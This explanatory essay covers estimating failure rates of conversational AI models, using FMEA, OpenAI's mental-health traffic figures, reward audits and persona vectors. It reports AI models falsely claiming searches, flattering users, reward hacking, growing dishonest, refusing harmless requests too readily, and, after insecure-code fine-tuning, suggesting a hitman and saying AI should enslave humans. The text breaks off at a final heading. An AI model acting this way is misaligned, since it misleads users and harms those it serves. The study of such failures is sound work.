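# Estimating how often a conversational AI model will fail in real use

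## What occurrence means and which rate to estimate

A conversational AI model is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. A failure mode is a specific, describable way that such a model goes wrong, such as claiming to have run a search it never ran, praising a bad business plan, or agreeing with a user who believes aircraft are following him. Developers can often describe failure modes before release, but what they usually know least about at that point is occurrence, which is how often a failure mode turns up in real use. Testers can show that a failure is possible by producing it once. But whether users will meet it ten times a day or a hundred thousand times a day has to be forecast, because their conversations haven't happened yet.

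### Severity, occurrence and detection

The vocabulary comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to list the ways a product might fail and decide which to deal with first. According to *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure* (Liu and Tang, 2022), the US Department of Defense proposed FMEA in 1949, and it later spread to aerospace, carmaking, medicine and food safety. *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) explains the terms with the Takata airbag. The failure mode was an inflator that exploded in a crash. The cause was a chemical that reacted explosively after long exposure to heat, and the effect was metal shards flying at the passenger. Nobody predicted this during design. The recall has since reached 67 million airbags, and 26 deaths have been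 reported.

An FMEA team gives every failure mode three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is. Occurrence is how likely the failure is to happen. Detection is how likely the failure is to slip past the checks, so a 10 means the checks would miss it. The team multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. Renu points out that this multiplication can rank a failure that could kill someone below a trivial one if the deadly failure is rare and easy to spot.

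Severity, occurrence and detection are worth rating separately even for someone who distrusts the product of the three. A frightening transcript from a tester is evidence about severity and hardly any evidence about occurrence, yet it can easily inflate the frequency estimate. In Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, the FMEA specialist Carl Carlson defines the occurrence rating as one the team sets without regard to severity or to the likelihood of detection.

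Published scales give a failure rate for each rating. Here is the scale that Liu and Tang print, beside one for vehicle parts from a consultancy's reference card, *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*. The rates are converted to a common base of 100,000.

| Rating | Liu and Tang's label | Liu and Tang's rate | The same, per 100,000 | Vehicle card, per 100,000 items over their design life |
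|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Extremely high | 1 in 2 or more | 50,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| 9 | Very high | 1 in 3 | 33,333 | 5,000 |
| 8 | Slightly high | 1 in 8 | 12,500 | 2,000 |
| 7 | High | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | Middle high | 1 in 80 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 5 | Middle | 1 in 400 | 250 | 200 |
| 4 | Relatively low | 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | Low | 1 in 15,000 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 2 | Slightly low | 1 in 150,000 | 0.67 | 10 |
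| 1 | Hardly occurs | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.067 | 1 or fewer |

The scales differ considerably. A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is a 3 on the vehicle card, a 4 on Liu and Tang's scale, and a 5 in Carlson's worked example of a power steering pump. On the radiotherapy scale in *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac*, a 10 begins at 5%, which Liu and Tang would rate 7. Carlson calls the rating relative and largely subjective, and told one reader that future standards would drop the failure rates so that people wouldn't rely on them too heavily. A model forecast should probably do the reverse, giving an estimated failure rate and converting it to a rating only at the end, if someone needs one.

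Engineers can often fill in such a scale because most parts have a record of past failures. In *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?*, a radiotherapy team rated the device whose moving leaves shape the treatment beam. The team had 16,855 weekly test results from 11 machines, covering May 2014 to June 2021. It divided the number of failed tests by the total and looked up the percentage in a table. Carmakers can also use public records. Renu counts about 247,000 reports, going back to 1949, in the US road-safety regulator's recall data. A recall report doesn't give a failure rate by itself, but it shows designers which parts have failed before and why.

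Where no record exists, teams rely on judgement. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* uses expert ratings for lack of robust historical data on people working beside robots. Experts picked from ten verbal descriptions running from "very unlikely" to "frequent", which gives a number from 1 to 10 that is not based on counted events.

### Why a new model has no record

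A new conversational model is closer to the robot than to the beam-shaping device because of how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, while the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning on example conversations then teaches it to respond like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Every stage adjusts the same weights, so the finished model has no separate search-reporting part with a service record that an engineer could look up.

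Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk. They add that developers have no complete blueprint of these systems' internal logic because they fit the systems to data. They also say that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere.

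A forecaster should consider the previous version's failure record. Carlson names three inputs to an occurrence rating: the field history of similar items, the preventive controls in the design, and how much of the design is new. With models, the changes in design can matter far more than the field history. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations rose from 27% for the 15 August version to 92% for the 3 October version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the increase overstates the change in ordinary use. But the company also estimated that bad replies to real users in challenging mental-health conversations fell by 65%, so a failure count from August would have been a poor guide to October.

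Other records exist, but they serve different purposes. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies FMEA to ChatGPT using OpenAI's public status log. Its failure modes are demand spikes, browser incompatibilities and excessive captcha requests. These are failures of the service, which can run normally while the model gives a false reply. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses public incident reports. Such reports are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they provide no denominator for a failure rate, since nobody reports the conversations in which nothing happened.

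As a shortcut, Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests starting from validation data, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%, or 6,000 per 100,000. This holds only if the validation cases resemble those in real use. Ranjith also lists real-world performance and the frequency of each scenario as inputs, and describes accuracy dropping by 8 to 15% when a device moves to other countries or older equipment. The mismatch between test cases and real ones could be far larger for a model that anyone may ask about anything.

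Even with its weights fixed, a model does not answer the same way every time. For each next fragment of text it assigns probabilities to the candidates, and the software normally draws one at random in proportion. The same question can get a sound reply on Monday and a false one on Tuesday. The chance that one particular prompt produces the failure when the model answers it once is the prompt's elicitation probability. The occurrence per reply is the average of these chances over everything that users send:

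occurrence = sum over all prompts of (the prompt's share of traffic × its elicitation probability)

A forecast can be wrong about what share of users' prompts a given prompt makes up, or about how likely the model is to fail on it (its elicitation probability). A tester who tries a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will nearly always see a good reply and may well conclude that the prompt is safe.

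Suppose a model falsely claims to have run a search in 30 of every 100,000 replies. Both scales in the table put that rate between two low ratings. Carlson's rule is to take the higher one, which gives a 4 or a 3, depending on the scale. At one billion replies a day, the same rate produces 300,000 false claims a day. The developer of a widely used model therefore has to estimate rates that an engineer of car parts would call "low". A test of 1,000 typical replies is too small for this, because about three times in four it would find no false claims.

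### Replies, conversations, users and weeks

A failure rate can be measured per reply, per conversation, per user, or per user-week, meaning one user active in one week. The choice of unit can greatly change how common the same failures appear. In an invented week, 20,000 users hold 100,000 conversations and receive one million replies, of which 300 contain the failure. Those 300 failures could fall on 300 different users, or on 15 users who each received ten failed replies in each of two conversations.

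| Rate | 300 failures among 300 users | 300 failures among 15 users |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 replies | 30 | 30 |
| Per 100,000 conversations | 300 | 30 |
| Per 100,000 users in that week | 1,500 | 75 |

The rate per reply is the same in both weeks, but the rate per user differs twentyfold. No fixed multiplier converts one rate to the other, because the conversion depends on how concentrated the failures are among users.

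The choice of unit should depend on how the harm occurs. A false search claim does harm in a single reply, so replies are the natural unit. A conversation in which the model gradually gives in to a delusion may contain no single reply that a reviewer would mark as wrong. OpenAI similarly notes that signs of danger from users can be subtle and spread across messages. In such cases, someone has to read and count whole conversations. Growing dependence on the model takes even longer to develop, so the user-week makes more sense than the reply. Any count of users needs a stated period, because the share who have ever encountered a failure can only rise over time.

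The reply is still a reasonable default unit. Tests produce replies, and two models can answer the same prompts and get rates that can be compared. But a rate per reply gives a person who sends 500 messages 500 times the weight of a person who sends one, so it mostly describes the experience of heavy users.

### All traffic, or only where the risk arises

The denominator raises a second choice. A model can falsely claim a search only where a search would be to the point. Suppose that 2% of replies answer a request to look something up, and that the model makes the false claim in 1.5% of those. Then the rate is 1,500 per 100,000 in the risky situation and 30 per 100,000 in all traffic:

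rate in all traffic = share of replies in the risky situation × failure rate in that situation

The share of traffic in the risky situation is the exposure.

FMEA has a settled answer to which of the two rates is the occurrence. A reader told Carlson that a part specified in the wrong material is bound to fail, so its occurrence should be 10. Carlson replied with the example of a bicycle brake cable that corrodes because the designer chose the wrong material, and rated it 5. He explained that the team is judging how likely the bad choice and the break are to occur together during the product's design life, not how likely the cable is to break once the wrong material is in it. Another reader argued that a software bug should always get a 10, because the program fails every time it follows the faulty path. Carlson also disagreed with this. The objection fails for a conversational model because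 users decide how often the conversation follows the faulty path.

So occurrence in the engineer's sense is the rate in all traffic, which gives the volume of harm. But a developer who records only that rate will struggle to explain why it changed. If a redesigned app leads people to ask for searches twice as often, the overall rate in the example rises from 30 to 60 per 100,000 even though the model is the same. The rate within the risky situation is also fairer for comparing two models and more useful for applying a forecast to a new group of users. Its weakness is that someone must decide what counts as the situation. Counting only explicit requests for a search will probably give a higher rate than counting every question about current events, and neither definition is wrong. It is safest to record the exposure and the failure rate separately, along with the definition of the situation.

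### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

Figures that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025 show how much these choices matter. Alongside an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI estimated how common three kinds of sensitive conversation were in its production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with the released model.

| What the conversations indicated | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
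|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% (70 per 100,000) | 0.01% (10 per 100,000) |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% (150 per 100,000) | 0.05% (50 per 100,000) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (150 per 100,000) | 0.03% (30 per 100,000) |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, as one would expect if people who show such signs also write about other things. If 100,000 weekly users sent 20 messages each, for example, the psychosis row would mean that 200 of the two million messages came from 70 people, or about three each. The attachment row would mean 600 messages from 150 people, or four each. The same calculation would be unreliable for the suicide row, because OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit indicators but counted messages with either explicit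 or implicit ones.

Adding up a column would also be a mistake, because some users and messages show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI describes the figures as an initial analysis that may change materially, and explains that a detector for such rare conversations has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

All six percentages in the table measure exposure, meaning what users bring to the model, and none measures how often ChatGPT failed. The 0.15% counts people who write about a plan to die, whether they receive a careful reply with a crisis line number or a dreadful one.

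OpenAI reported only relative changes in failures. In real traffic, replies that did not fully comply with the company's guidelines became 65% less frequent both for challenging mental-health conversations and for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% less frequent for emotional reliance. We can't calculate how often failures occur from these reductions without knowing the rate before the update. If the older model answered half of the messages in the psychosis row badly, failures fell from 5 to 1.75 per 100,000 messages. If it answered 4% of them badly, failures fell from 0.4 to 0.14 per 100,000. Both are 65% reductions, but the failure rates differ by a factor of more than twelve.

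The test score cannot fill this gap. The updated model fell short on 8% of the hard mental-health conversations, and 8% of 10 per 100,000 would be 0.8 per 100,000. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The calculation needs a failure rate from ordinary conversations of this kind, which OpenAI did not publish.

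### Writing the failure down

To count failures, people first have to agree on which replies are failures. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each sensitive area and had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the judgements. With experts disagreeing on roughly a quarter of the cases, the measured rate may depend as much on who grades the replies as on which model wrote them. The phrase "does not fully comply" is also so broad that it could presumably cover both a reply that encourages a delusion and one that is merely clumsy. A forecast that combines the two is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model.

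A usable definition starts from behaviour that a grader, whether a person or another model, can observe. One example is "The reply states that the model has searched for something, and the system log shows no search in this conversation", which the grader can check against a record. To apply the definition "The model lies about searching", the grader would have to guess at an intention.

The developer next decides how to treat boundary cases, preferably with sample replies. An offer to search does not count. A phrase like "recent reports suggest" is harder to classify because it hints at a search without claiming one, so the developer has to decide whether it counts and write the decision down. If a search returned an error but the reply presents results anyway, the wording above would miss it, because the log shows a search. Most people would want to count that reply, so the wording has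 to change. Definitions normally go through several rounds of such revision.

The remaining parts of the definition are the unit, the population and the time window, which together set the denominator. The unit might be one model reply. The population is the traffic that the forecast covers, such as all replies in the consumer app in every language, excluding use by the developer's own staff and by outside companies that build on the model. If the developer also wants the rate among requests for a search, the definition has to describe those requests just as carefully. The time window might be the first 28 days after release. Without a time window, no result could show that the forecast was wrong, because the rate might still match it in a later month.

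All of this should stay fixed until the window closes. OpenAI warns that its guides and measuring tools change over time and that later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A developer who improves the definition halfway through the window should also keep counting under the old one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the rate came from the model or from the new definition.

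## Finding likely habits in the rewards and training data

A developer can start looking for failures before anyone tests the finished model. The developer already has the example answers from fine-tuning, the procedures that scored answers in reinforcement learning, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If a scoring procedure gives higher scores to answers that flatter the user, the model will probably flatter more at the end of training than at the start, and the developer can check this without any user conversations.

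### Auditing a reward signal

The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers translates into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal reward scores for two answers mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. To identify which feature of an answer earned its score, a reward audit changes one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

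The auditor starts with questions whose answers could plausibly show the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 per feature, and for sycophancy they wrote questions in which the user states an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. A language model then rewrites an ordinary answer to add more of the feature. In one of their examples, it adds "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" before a plain sentence about the health benefits of exercise. Rewriting tends to change other things too, so comparing the flattering version with the original would mix the effect of the flattery with the effects of those other changes. The team therefore had the language model rewrite the flattering answer back into a plain one, and compared the two rewrites.

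The reward model scores both answers in every pair. The auditor records how often the feature raised the score and by how much on average, since a feature that raises nearly every score slightly may matter less than one that raises some scores a lot. People must then choose between the same two answers, because rewarding a feature that readers want is not a fault.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. (With 100 questions, chance could move the second figure by about ten points.) People mostly liked the lists too, and the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, but they disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The team also tested three commercial models as judges, which developers often use in place of human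 raters. These chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.

An audit shows which features the scoring encourages, but not whether the model has learned them. The last step is therefore to give the same prompts to successive checkpoints and count how often each feature appears in the answers, using the same written definition each time. A feature that earns extra reward and becomes more common across checkpoints is a strong candidate for a habit in the released model.

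### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for a mostly harmless habit. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI counted how often the habit appeared and traced it to a particular reward.

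After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. As with its mental-health figures, it did not publish the underlying rates. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

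The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI broke the traffic down by personality. ChatGPT let users pick a style of conversation, and the "Nerdy" option gave the model an instruction to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

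(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

In an invented sample of 100,000 responses with 300 goblin mentions, 200 mentions would fall in the 2,500 responses from the Nerdy personality and 100 in the 97,500 others. The rate would be 8,000 per 100,000 for Nerdy responses and 103 per 100,000 for the rest. A tester who tried only the default personality would have seen the lower rate and missed most of the goblin mentions.

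The concentration suggested that training for the personality was responsible. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher, "with positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets". That percentage is a share of datasets, not the chance that a creature word raised the score of any one answer. OpenAI did not publish the size of the uplift.

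The model had also written these answers itself, unlike the rewritten pairs in the other study. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the goblin. This hardly matters for a forecast, since goblins would become more common either way, but someone trying to repair the reward would need to know which one it favoured.

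Goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI counted mentions during training, both with the Nerdy instruction and without it. As mentions increased with the instruction, they increased "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it. The levels could still be far apart. For instance, mentions could have tripled from 2,000 to 6,000 per 100,000 samples with the instruction and from 30 to 90 without it. All the training adjusts the same weights, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Parallel growth is good evidence for that, though another reward that favoured the same words everywhere could produce a similar pattern.

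Reuse of the model's own answers probably strengthened the habit. Developers often include outputs from reinforcement learning in later fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers contain the tic, the tic becomes more common in the model's output, and fine-tuning on that output makes the model even more likely to produce it. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI didn't report training a model without these examples, so we don't know how much of the habit came from reuse.

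OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and OpenAI measured another increase over GPT-5.4 even though the new model never had a Nerdy option. A forecaster who knew only how the mentions were split between personalities would have expected retiring Nerdy to remove about two thirds of them, and would have wrongly expected the next model to stay low. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query.

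OpenAI knew which word to audit because people had noticed it in use. Before release, a developer could look for candidates by comparing word and phrase counts between a checkpoint and the previous model, then auditing the words and phrases whose counts rose most. This should work well for verbal tics, but it would be much less useful for failures with no fixed wording, such as agreeing with a false belief.

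### Biases from raters and training data

Many habits come from the human choices used to train reward models, rather than from a special personality reward. People have mild preferences, and training can exaggerate them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind their four reward models. Raters had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

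The reward models favored such features far more than people did. Across the five features, the average correlation between an answer having more of the feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people who judged the rewritten pairs. To test whether the training data caused this, the team retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the answer with the feature lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, which supports that explanation. For sycophancy, the retraining overcorrected, and disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Developers who repair a reward after an audit should therefore audit it again.

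Raters can also choose only between the answers in front of them. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a collection of such choices called the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and developers have since used it to train more than 200 models. For the harmlessness part, paid workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies that had won these comparisons:

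| What the winning reply was like | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: it refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: it was nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

A model that learns from these comparisons is rewarded for failing to answer. A forecaster who saw the table could reasonably predict evasive replies to sensitive questions, and might look for groups of users who would get more of them. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of the data than in the helpfulness part. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three models on the dataset, the models refused harmless requests too readily, and more so for some demographic groups than others. The team deliberately used old, small models with little safety training, so the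 size of the effect doesn't show how large it would be in a current product. It is still useful, and takes little effort, to read a sample of winning answers and judge whether each one is good, rather than whether it is better than the one it beat.

### Side effects far from the trained task

The audits described so far test for features that somebody has already thought of, usually in the tasks that the reward covers, but training can also change behaviour that nobody was checking. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband,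 and declared that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Comparison models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content, which makes it harder to judge a dataset by scanning it for bad material.

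A 20% rate would mean 20,000 failures per 100,000 replies, which would be catastrophic for a product, but it applies to a handful of questions the researchers picked, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The rate also rose when a question asked for its answer in the format of the training data. The researchers warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. In later work they describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A commercial training set is unlikely to contain anywhere near that proportion of sabotaged examples, so a forecaster can learn from the experiment what kind of failure to look for, but very little about how often it will occur.

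Evidence also comes from less contrived training. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment in 2025 after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem discovered after release. The dataset's subject would not have suggested that it was risky.

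Training on plain errors can have a similar effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Even decent human writing may carry some risk. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers from a public question site. Both the highest-voted and the lowest-voted answers produced it, but the lowest-voted produced more.

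Ye and colleagues tested how well people can foresee such effects by reading the data. They asked machine-learning researchers to identify a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets. The team had built the collection around surprising side effects, so both the researchers and the model would presumably do better on ordinary data. Even so, an expert who finds nothing worrying in the data provides only weak reassurance, and the result suggests having a strong model read each fine-tuning set and name possible side effects before training.

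### Persona vectors

Another way to look for side effects is to measure the model's internal numbers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic in 2025, proposed finding the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or dishonesty, and called it a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the calculation as a difference between two averages:

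persona vector = mean activations for answers that show the trait − mean activations for answers that do not

The two groups of answers come from giving the same model opposite instructions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses five instructions that encourage each trait and five that discourage it. For harmlessness, one instruction describes a safe and responsible AI, and its opposite describes an AI with no safety constraints.

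Once the developer has the vector and has scaled it to length one, any other set of activations gets a position along it. The developer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, an operation called projection. To screen a training set in advance, the developer runs its answers through the model as it stands before training, does the same with a matched set of sound answers, and subtracts:

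shift of the training set = mean projection of its answers − mean projection of the matched answers

A positive shift along the dishonesty vector means that training on this data may make the model more dishonest. The developer can do the same calculation after training, or at every checkpoint, by asking the model neutral questions before training and again at that point, then subtracting the earlier mean projection from the later one.

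Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this change during fine-tuning and how much of the trait the model then expressed, but their own results are more mixed. The vectors predicted the changes well in the experiment with wrong answers. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism changed most after training in all four subjects, and the same three traits had already risen in the training data as the answers became more wrong. A developer who had checked the data before training would have known what kind of problems to expect.

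The same team then ran a harder test with 12 facts from recent news. For each fact, they built two training sets around the same false version. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, the instructions described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two sets had similar positions along every persona vector. The vectors could be used to detect that both sets were false, but not to tell which would cause more misalignment. Filters that read the text did worse. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set.

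Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the amount of misalignment tracked how far the model's activations still ranked the true statement above the false one after training. For the sets built on instructions to assert the falsehood, the correlation across the facts was 0.96 on one group of test questions and 0.77 on another, with a fact about Pluto as the exception. This can be measured only after training on the data, and the researchers say it doesn't determine the exact rate of misaligned answers.

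A developer who looks only at the raw shift between a fine-tuned model and its starting point may also mistake the general effect of fine-tuning for a change in character. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of a small model, each trained towards a different trait. All the copies moved in a partly shared direction, which accounted for about half the length of a typical shift. Even copies with opposite behaviour moved the same way overall. A second copy, fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind, is a fairer baseline.

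A model's activations can partly predict where a side effect will appear. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answer to each question would be afterwards. Their predictions explained between 20 and 50% of the variation between questions, which could help a tester decide which questions to try first. The questions came from an existing harmfulness benchmark and from language models asked for common user questions, so the result may not hold for real traffic.

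### Why a direction is not a rate

Even a perfect audit would be hard to convert into a frequency. Reinforcement learning usually balances a higher reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose, as an idealisation, that training reaches the best possible balance, that a feature adds the same amount u to every answer's score, and that answers with and without it score alike in all other respects. Then

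odds of the feature after training = odds before × e^(u/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a feature that appears in 1 of every 100,000 replies before training and adds 0.5 to the score. If β is 0.5, it ends up in about 3 replies per 100,000. If β is 0.1, it ends up in about 148. The audit result is the same in both cases, and the rates differ by a factor of more than fifty. Actual training is messier than the formula, because developers combine several rewards, stop before the balance point and often add further stages afterwards. The sign of u is a far better guide than its size.

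Counting at checkpoints produces a rate only for the prompts that the developer used. Reweighting the counts by each situation's share of traffic would give a fair forecast if those prompts resembled what people type into ChatGPT, but they may contain far more coding problems and exam questions, and far fewer long conversations with someone who is upset. With invented counts of 8,000 goblins per 100,000 Nerdy samples and 100 per 100,000 others, and OpenAI's figure of 2.5% for Nerdy's share of traffic, reweighting would give 0.025 × 8,000 + 0.975 × 100, or about 298 per 100,000 replies.

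For each suspected failure, the developer can record whether it is likely to become more or less common, the evidence for this, and the situations in which the reward applied. If the previous model's rate is known, the forecast should be above or below it accordingly. For example, if the old model made a false search claim in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and the new training rewards such claims and makes them more common at successive checkpoints, the central estimate should be above 30. The developer needs replies to realistic prompts to estimate how far above, and can use the list of suspected failures to choose those prompts. A random test of 1,000 replies would include only about 25 from a personality with 2.5% of the traffic, so a developer who suspects that personality should sample it separately, then weight the results by its share of traffic.

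## Feedback loops that make a failure more frequent

A reward that favours a behaviour only slightly can still make it common, because training may apply the same preference many times. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins became more frequent through a loop inside OpenAI's own training, in which the model's answers were used as material for the next round. Other loops involve the public. Users approve of a certain kind of reply, the developer trains on their approval, and the next model gives more replies of that kind. To forecast how often a failure will occur when such a loop reinforces it, the developer needs to know how much a round of training can multiply its frequency.

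### How a small bonus compounds

The earlier formula for the odds of a feature after training follows from the balance between reward and penalty. Training aims for the highest value of

average score − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

where both averages run over the new model's answers to a prompt and β is again the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best possible model in a few lines. If training makes one answer slightly more likely, the objective changes in proportion to

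score of the answer − β × (ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + 1)

At the optimum this quantity must be equal for all answers. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

new probability = starting probability × e^(score/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

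If the feature adds u to an answer's score and the answers are otherwise alike, training multiplies the probability of each answer with the feature by an extra factor of e^(u/β). Z is the same for all answers, so it cancels when we divide the total probability of answers with the feature by that of answers without it. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(u/β).

Suppose a feature appears in 1 of every 10,000 replies and u/β is 2. Since e² is about 7.4, one round of training raises the rate to about 7.4 in 10,000. If the next round starts from the new model, with the penalty measured from that model and the same bonus, the odds grow by another factor of about 7.4.

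| Rounds of training | Odds multiplied by | Rate per 100,000 replies | Chance that a test of 1,000 typical replies contains no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 74 | 48% |
| 2 | 55 | 543 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 403 | 3,878 (about 3.9%) | almost zero |
| 4 | 2,981 | 22,966 (about 23%) | almost zero |

The preference behind this growth can be very weak. If β is 0.1, the bonus in the table is 0.2, and a score gap of that size means a rater would choose the answer with the feature 55% of the time. A developer who ran the 1,000-reply test before each round could easily see no cases of the behaviour in two tests, then find it in one reply out of 26 two rounds later.

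### Why real training stops short or overshoots

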